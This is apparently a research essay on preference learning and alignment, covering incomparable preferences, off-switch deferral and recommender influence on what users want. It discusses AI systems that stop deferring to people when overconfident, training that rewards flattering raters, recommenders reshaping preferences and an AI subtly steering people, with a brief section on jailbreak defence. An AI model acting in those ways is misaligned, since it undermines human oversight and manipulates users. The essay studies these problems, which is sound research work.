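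A set can also represent what the learner doesn't know. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with every model that fits a person's statements, and conclude that the person prefers one option only if all the models agree. More data shrinks such a set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can shrink it further than demonstrations, because people can compare any two courses of action, while a demonstration only compares one course of action with others that have the same starting point. But if the woman has no ranking of A and B, the set will never shrink to a single weight, however many accurate answers she gives.

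A learner can represent both a person's missing rankings and its own uncertainty about that person's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a learner that assumes a person has two utility functions and puts a probability distribution over what they might be. In the paper's example, a simulated person could keep both options when each was better on one of the two functions. From 100 such choices, the learner recovered two utility functions that would produce the same choices as the originals.

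### Three jobs and three decision rules

Suppose the local council offers the woman a third job (C), which she scores at 5.9 for both pay and meaning, so it gets 5.9 at every weight.

| Weight on pay | A (charity) | B (bank) | C (council) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

No job beats another at every weight. C is never the best of the three, but its worst score is higher than A's or B's. Three common decision rules give three different recommendations.

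| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if another beats it at every weight | A, B or C |
| E-admissibility: keep only options that are best at some weight | A or B |
| Maximin: take the option with the best worst case | C |

E-admissibility rules out C, the only job that maximin selects. The argument for rejecting C is that another job will be better whatever weight she settles on. The argument for taking it is that C is never more than 0.9 points behind the best job, while A and B can each be 1.6 points behind.

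Comparisons between pairs of jobs can't show whether she follows maximality or E-admissibility. C is better than A at weights above 0.525, and better than B at weights below 0.475, so both rules permit C in either pair. The rules differ only when all three jobs are available. A learner trained on pairs, as most reward models are, would have to get the rule from somewhere else.

A less obvious problem with maximin is that it compares scores across different weights. Suppose we add four times the weight on pay to every job's score. This doesn't change the order of the jobs at any weight. But A now scores 8 at every weight, while C can score as low as 7.1 and B as low as 6.4, so maximin recommends A. The rule makes sense only if a point means the same at every weight, and her choices don't establish that.

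Asking is better than applying any of these rules if she might be able to narrow the range. If she decides that pay deserves a weight of at most 0.45, A beats both other jobs at every remaining weight. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 25% chance that she has an exact weight. Finding out an exact weight is worth 0.4 points on average, so a question is worth 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 points as a way of discovering what she wants. Even when there is nothing to discover, she may want to make the decision herself, which is a good reason to ask about a career but usually not about a sandwich.

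The learner could also look for another job for her. One that scored 7 for both pay and meaning would beat all three at every weight, so nobody would have to resolve her conflict between the two.

### What "I can't compare them" adds

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. It uses the last answer, which developers commonly discard as an error, as evidence that a person's goals conflict.

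In their model, each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, as in the Boltzmann model. With two goals, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's advantage on each. The scores are

$$\text{first better: } \tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{second better: } -\tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{equal: } \alpha \qquad \text{incomparable: } \gamma\,\tfrac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{\sqrt{2}} + \beta$$

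$\alpha$ is the person's general tendency to call options equal, $\beta$ is their general tendency to call them incomparable, and $\gamma$ is how strongly they react to conflict. The bank beats the charity by 4 points on pay and loses by 4 on meaning, so its total advantage is zero but the conflict is large. The figures below use $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
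|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and charity | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| Two identical jobs | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| Charity job with the bank's pay, and the charity's actual offer | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |

A learner that saw only forced choices would predict an even split in both of the first two rows. With four answers, it can tell the two rows apart.

The last row shows a weakness of the model. The better-paid charity job is just as meaningful as the original, so there is no tradeoff between them, but the model still predicts that people will call the two incomparable 29% of the time. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because their score depends on how much the two advantages differ in size, not on whether they favor different options.

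They also prove that, even with unlimited data, four answers let the learner work out only the total of a person's goals and, up to an unknown scale, how the goals conflict. With two goals, it can't tell which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals predict the same answers. Developers also have to tell the learner how many goals there are.

Training is also harder. "Incomparable" should be likely when either job pays much more but is much less meaningful than the other, and unlikely when the jobs are equal in pay and meaning. The learner's error for that answer is therefore low at both extremes and high in between. Standard training methods are guaranteed to find the best solution only when the error has a single valley, so the learner may settle on a poor one.

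The answer "incomparable" is also ambiguous. Drago and colleagues note that people may give it because the question was unclear or information was missing, but their model covers only conflict between goals. Developers would need to ask a follow-up question to tell these cases apart.

### A range of scores for each answer

Most existing datasets contain only forced choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) looks for signs of "hidden context" in such data. Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but that the learner can't see, such as who was answering or which goal they had in mind.

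"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when choices depend on information the learner can't see, such as who is choosing, standard reward learning ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins. Borda count ignores how much people care. In the paper's example, an assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users are too well off to need information about a grant for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to 20% of students and minus one point to the other 80%, because it gets in their way. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. No method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

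Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In one version, each option has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that people choose $a$ over $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When they trained on only one kind of judgment, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two without labelling them, it explained only 53%, so the method had detected the hidden context.

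They then used the ranges to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of these prompts. When they instead judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, this fell to 13% in the more successful version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method works much like maximin and would favour job C.

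The method is less informative about one person's missing rankings. If the woman used a different weight each time she had to choose, the method could correctly give A and B wide ranges and C a narrow one. But it could produce the same ranges for a group where some people always put pay first and others always put meaning first, or for one person whose tastes changed with her mood. A wide range is therefore a reason to investigate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine such cases themselves.

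It also draws each option's score separately, although the woman applies the same weight to both jobs when she compares them. Even if the learner has the correct average and spread for the charity's original offer and for its slightly improved one, it will predict that she picks the improved offer only 66% of the time. In fact, she would always pick it, because it is the same job with more pay.

### Forced choices and the decision to defer

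Forced choices can also make an AI system less likely to leave decisions to people. In the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with a plan can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. Benavoli and colleagues extend the model so that the robot first learns the person's preferences from her choices. The robot aims to get the best result for her, so it defers only if that helps her.

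Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of making a person 2 points better off and a 40% chance of making her 2 points worse off.

| What the robot does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Defers, and she never makes mistakes | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Defers, and she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time | 0.54 × 2 − 0.04 × 2 = 1.0 |

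Deferring is best here unless she is wrong more than 40% of the time. But if the robot were certain that the plan would help, it would expect 2 points from going ahead and only 1.8 from deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain what a person wants never does best by deferring to her if she sometimes makes mistakes, even if the robot is wrong about what she wants.

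One paper concludes that a learner must keep track of its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, each robot received 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best guess about the person's utility never deferred, while those that also estimated how wrong the guess might be sometimes did.

Missing rankings matter because they can look like mistakes. Suppose the woman never errs, but when she has to choose between incomparable jobs, she uses whatever weight on pay comes to mind. If these weights average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that she picks job $x$ over job $y$ is approximately

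$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{U_{0.5}(x) - U_{0.5}(y)}{0.1 \times |\Delta_{\text{pay}} - \Delta_{\text{meaning}}|}\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is $x$'s advantage on that feature. She then picks the charity's improved offer over the bank's only 63% of the time. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she makes a lot of mistakes. If it is also certain what that function is, it will stop deferring to her.

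Forced choices do this damage only when the learner is also overconfident, since the uncertain robot in the table would still defer to someone who was wrong 30% of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that options are incomparable, and have the robot judge results by several utilities at once. They prove that no other action is better than deferring to the person, if the person makes no mistakes. But deferring may not be better than the other actions either. If the robot is considering moving the woman from the charity to the bank, going ahead and deferring could both be permissible, so something else has to make the robot ask her. They also acknowledge that their guarantees can fail if the robot and the person disagree about the facts.

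### Is a 50% probability enough?

Many engineers would object that none of this is necessary. A learner that predicts the woman will pick each job half the time seems to have captured everything about her missing ranking.

A predicted choice probability may be accurate, but people choose inconsistently for several reasons. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) offers methods for identifying which of the three causes in its title could explain a pattern of random choices. These methods use the whole pattern, which carries much more information than one probability.

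Choice percentages for pairs of jobs don't show why the woman picks C less often. If her weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, she picks A over B 50% of the time and each of them over C 56% of the time. Another woman might be indifferent between A and B, like C slightly less (a utility gap of 0.25), and choose by the Boltzmann model. Her percentages would match the first woman's for every pair. But C is a worse job for her, while for the first woman it is a reasonable way to avoid a bad outcome.

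Offering all three jobs at once would distinguish the two women. The first would never pick C, because it isn't the best job at any weight, and the second would pick it about 28% of the time. So the objection is partly right, since a learner with enough menus and a good model of random weights could recover the range from 0.3 to 0.7 without being told that any jobs were incomparable. It still couldn't determine whether each weight was her real preference that day or an arbitrary way to choose between jobs she couldn't rank.

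Developers would make the opposite mistake if they treated every even split as a missing ranking, because most of the mixing in Adeney's experiment had other causes.

### The cost of deferring too often

A system that asks whenever it finds no clear winner would ask very often. If two options have unrelated scores on several goals, and the system defers unless one option is better on all of them, it would defer on 50% of decisions with two goals, 94% with five and 99.8% with ten. Limiting the range of weights each goal can have would lower these figures. However, Benavoli and colleagues also expect a robot that models several utilities to defer more often, because it has more to be uncertain about.

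Benavoli and colleagues' model can include a penalty for each message. In the example with the 60% chance of success, deferring to someone who never makes mistakes gains 0.8 points over acting immediately, so the robot stops asking if the penalty for a question is larger than that. They advise people who want to stay in control not to penalize the robot for asking. That is reasonable for major decisions, but an assistant with no penalty for asking would interrupt someone's work to ask about the font in an email.

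Frequent questions could also make people worse supervisors. If someone gets so many requests that she starts approving them without reading, her error rate rises. In the same example, the robot would do better to act alone once that rate passes 40%. Some companies may have little reason to prevent this, because many charge by use, as Benavoli and colleagues point out. They describe a "corporate" strategy in which the robot suggests whatever the person is most likely to accept. If she never makes mistakes and the robot knows what she wants, it can suggest any slight improvement and she will accept it, so reaching the best option can take many rounds.

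A system can save its questions for choices where a lot is at stake. When people can't choose because two options are almost the same, picking one at random does them little harm. If each option is much better in a different way, as with the charity and the bank, the system should usually ask, especially if the decision is hard to reverse. It can also ask about the conflict itself instead of each new pair of options. If the woman says once that pay deserves a weight of at most 0.45, the system can rank many later job offers without asking her again.

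## What should an AI system aim at if asking helps to form the answer?

Asking the woman how much weight pay deserves could change her answer as well as record it. A week of questions about salaries might leave her caring more about money. Recommender systems can change the preferences of millions of people in the same way. A video service can find the films a viewer already likes, or it can show him so much of something else that he comes to like that instead. He is satisfied either way, so his satisfaction doesn't show which happened.

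### One viewer judged by three standards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first and scores a showing at −100, but one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. Suppose there are five steps, and leaving him alone always scores 0.

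| Whose preferences count | Show videos every time | Leave him alone | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −500 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 400 = 300 | 0 | Show the videos |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | 0 | Show the videos |

If the system evaluates each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, changing his preferences scores better than leaving them alone when there are at least three steps. If it uses his final preferences throughout, changing them scores better even when there is only one step, because the system ignores his original objection.

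Whether Bob's initial preferences are a safe standard depends on the story. Suppose the videos are operas, which Bob finds tedious at first and then loves. The numbers are the same, but going by his initial preferences now keeps him from something he would be glad to have discovered. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a case sometimes can't identify the right standard. If Bob had instead been a conspiracy theorist from the start, going by his initial preferences would reward the system for keeping him one, even if he later began to change his mind.

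A system that goes by initial preferences can still have reasons to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, although he would by then score each step at −10.

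Carroll and colleagues match these standards to existing methods, with some simplification. Recommenders that learn from clicks come closest to using people's preferences at each step. Standard RLHF comes closest to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Training can therefore reward an answer for winning the rater over, for example by flattery.

A designer might try to remove the incentive by making the system plan only a step or two ahead. That would protect Bob under the second standard but make clickbait worse, because clickbait wins attention immediately and loses trust later. Or the designer could use the preferences people would have had without the system as the target. This allows for ordinary growth, but it doesn't suit a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which is supposed to help people change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

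Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each one either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under the most cautious standard, which they propose, the system may act only if every possible version of the person considers the result at least as good as inaction. The original Bob objects to a single showing, so the system may not show him the videos, and the same would be true if they were operas.

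Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system knows all of Bob's possible reward functions and what would change one into another. Even with that knowledge, the system would have to decide which reward function to serve. A real system would also have to estimate those functions from Bob's imperfect choices and work out what he would have wanted if it had done nothing.

### Keeping preferences as the target

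Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, keeps human preferences as the machine's objective and treats changes in those preferences as a further problem to solve. The best argument for this is that people stay in charge of the machine's purpose, and a machine that is unsure what they want has a reason to ask them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if people change their minds only because they have learned something, a system can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. A man who switches to coffee after tasting it may have had the same underlying taste all along. But people also change by drifting, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to an addictive or oppressive environment, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. A system could add up the satisfaction of a person's past, present and future selves, but it would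 need to know how much weight to give each self, and asking the person today would reveal only their present view of that.

Such a system has to learn what people want now, how each of its actions would change what they want, and which of those changes are improvements. The first two are measurement problems, and the second is harder than anything in ordinary preference learning. The third requires a value judgment that no record of behaviour contains.

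Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't separate people's preferences from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone. Armstrong has also proposed a way to build a single utility function from the conflicting preferences people have.

1. Find a person's partial preferences, each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Armstrong looks for these in people's mental models instead of their behaviour, and acknowledges that this is his choice of definition.
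2. Collect them within a short period, using brief hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible.
3. Weight each one by its strength, with less weight for situations far from ordinary life.
4. Extend the partial preferences to cover every situation, put them on a common scale and add them up.
5. Adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences. For example, a wish to be more generous increases the weight on generosity.

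Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects it to stay stable when an AI system modifies itself. He also thinks that adding up conflicting preferences will usually produce a compromise. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could do charity work and play aggressive online games. Armstrong argues that even a rough version of the sum would rule out the worst outcomes, because it would include people's strong wishes to avoid disasters.

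The main objection is that the fourth step can create a ranking that the person never had. The woman scored the charity at 4 for pay and 8 for meaning, and the bank at 8 for pay and 4 for meaning, so the jobs tie if we add the scores. The charity wins by 10 to 8 if the common scale halves the scores for pay, and the bank wins by the same margin if it halves the scores for meaning. Armstrong would use the person's own exchange rate between pay and meaning, but the woman has only a range of rates.

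The second step also has a problem. Armstrong accepts that a question can create a partial preference where none existed, so he wants the questions to be brief. Brevity may not prevent this, because in the experiment on carbon surcharges, replacing the word "offset" with "tax" changed what some people chose. His method would also need to identify which activity in a person's brain stands for "rich", so it replaces inference from behaviour with a measurement that nobody can yet make.

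The finished function describes someone at one time, so using it can also lock in their initial preferences. Armstrong has suggested that if the function were safe enough, an AI system might subtly steer people towards it, since they would probably reject a machine's account of what they truly want.

### Following the norms for a role

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to treat preferences only as evidence. They think an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

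Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general AI assistant should aim to act as a good human assistant would. It would admit uncertainty about what the woman wants, help her understand both jobs without pretending to know which is better, leave room for her values to change, and refuse to harm other people for her. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this, because a rater who judges whether an answer is harmless is applying a standard, and may not be the person who will use the answer.

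One answer is that an AI system should follow norms agreed on by the people it affects. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the agreed norms could still give copyright holders a veto. The strongest argument for this is that people who will never agree on how to rank every outcome can often agree on some rules. They can also read the rules and argue about them, which is hard to do with a reward model.

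Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each group run its own system when people can't agree and the system hardly affects anyone outside the group. For other cases, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on. But developers would have to predict the result of a negotiation that never took place, with nothing to check the prediction against. Even real agreements depend on asking people what they think, and their judgments about harm can vary with the wording, as they did for the two reactor requests.

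The more serious objection is that a norm against manipulation doesn't specify which kinds of influence are manipulative. Bob's system would still have to treat conspiracy videos differently from operas. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences. Their approach replaces much of the problem of measuring preferences with the problem of choosing norms, but it makes the rest less urgent, because the assistant can follow those norms before it has learned what someone wants.

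### Setting a budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes measuring and limiting a system's effect on how people's preferences develop. The system still tries to improve people's well-being, which it has to estimate, but it must meet five conditions.

- It must not create too much conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- The person must broadly approve of the result when looking back.
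- It must not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it must protect their future options.

Bob would pass the second condition, since he is happy to have become a conspiracy theorist. The fourth condition would protect him if the videos misled him about the facts, and would still allow the operas.

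The third condition is the most distinctive. If $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the system's behaviour and $\pi_0$ for some baseline behaviour, it requires

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two average results. Suppose a viewer's appetite for short clips would stay at 40 out of 100 without the recommender, but rises to 45, 50, 55 and 60 over four weeks with it. The gaps are 5, 10, 15 and 20. A limit of 12 on each gap rules out what happens from the third week on, and a total budget of 40 runs out in the fourth.

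This formula misses some kinds of influence. Because it compares averages, it would show no influence from a system that was equally likely to push the viewer up or down by 30 points. The total budget also counts a 5-point shift lasting twenty weeks the same as a 50-point shift lasting two, although the limit on each gap can still rule out the larger shift.

Even so, influence may be easier to measure than preferences. Developers could give a recommender to a random half of a group of volunteers and later ask everyone the same questions. If the wording of the questions shifts both halves' answers equally, the shift cancels out when developers compare the averages. Kanwal and Tran cite such a study, in which people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarized. But these experiments measure the average effect on a group, and can't show what a particular viewer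 would have come to want. They can also mislead if using the system changes how people react to the wording.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest using little or no intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave the distance measure and the limits open. The main objection to their approach is that a strict limit also blocks welcome change. They acknowledge this for addiction, where protecting a person from influence could mean protecting the addiction. They criticize Carroll and colleagues' cautious standard because it would often lead to inaction, but a strict enough limit would do the same.

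### Giving people more options

The economist Robert Sugden, who with Infante and Lecouteux rejected the idea of a rational agent inside each person, proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. *The opportunity criterion* sets out this standard without assuming that anyone's preferences are coherent. It describes an economy in which traders compete to profit from customers who don't choose rationally, and shows that this economy meets the standard. Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that opportunity comes before welfare, and even before particular parts of well-being such as health.

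On Sugden's approach, a cafeteria counter with cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one with only cake. We don't need to know which he would take or whether his choice depends on what is at the front. For comparisons like this, the approach avoids the measurement problem because it requires facts about what people can get, not about what they want.

Many comparisons are less simple. A counter with cake and fruit and a counter with cake and soup each offer something the other lacks, so ranking them takes a further principle. (Sugden has proposed one way to handle such cases.) The idea also gives a recommender little guidance, because every film in the catalogue remains available whatever the service puts on the first screen, just as the cheap peanuts were available to the shopper who never noticed them.

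The economist Christian Schubert raises a different objection, that people may want to limit their own future options in order to develop. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who asks an assistant to refuse all her later requests for unhealthy food, then asks it for fast food. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, replies that his account is compatible with self-development and that people want such limits less often than Schubert suggests. But how often people want them is a fact about their preferences, so an assistant would have to find out whether a particular user does. *Taking psychology seriously* considers Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but says it draws too little on psychology.

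AI researchers have tried a similar idea in simulations. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions affect what happens next. If she can step to any of four neighbouring squares, her move has four possible outcomes, which is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. If blocks stop her on two sides, she can reach two squares or stay where she is, which is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. An assistant that moves the blocks away helps her without knowing where she wants to go.

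The researchers tested this on a grid where a simulated person had to reach a goal while the assistant moved blocks. In the more complex versions, the person collected significantly more reward with this assistant than with one using an earlier empowerment method, which did worse than random moves. The assistant never saw the goal, but the researchers needed it to judge whether the assistant had helped.

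More empowerment isn't always better for people. Someone who makes a promise or has a child gives up options on purpose. The measure of empowerment also depends on which outcomes count as different. An assistant that offers forty brands of toothpaste gives a person more distinguishable outcomes than one that offers two careers, and designers can correct this only by deciding which differences matter to people. So the assistant doesn't need to know the person's particular goal, but its designers still need a rough idea of what people care about.

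### Are human values only part of our models?

Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that "human values" are useful descriptions of behaviour and do not exist separately in the brain. They compare values to the summits of a mountain, where an observer may count one, two or three depending on how closely they look. If this is right, once designers have chosen a model of people and a method for learning from them, the system has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against.

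The best evidence for this view is that people's circumstances can predict their behavior better than their stated values can. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, 63% of seminary students with plenty of time helped a man slumped in their path, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. The view would also explain why questionnaires and lottery tasks give such different results when they measure people's attitudes to risk.

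But a description can depend on the observer and still be wrong. A map that puts a summit at the bottom of a valley is wrong at any level of detail, and so is a model in which people would rather have nothing than €15. Even the seminary students may have cared about both the stranger and being on time, with the hurry determining which mattered more at that moment. The experiment is evidence against predicting behaviour from a single value, but it is weaker evidence about whether the students had values at all.

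The sceptics' view also leaves open what a system should do. Some sceptics would avoid the question by limiting what AI systems can do or containing them, which requires knowing less about people's values. That won't help a recommender, which has to show something on the first screen. Another suggestion is to model people as they want to be modelled. But a system would have to ask people which description of themselves they prefer, and their answers could depend on how it asked.
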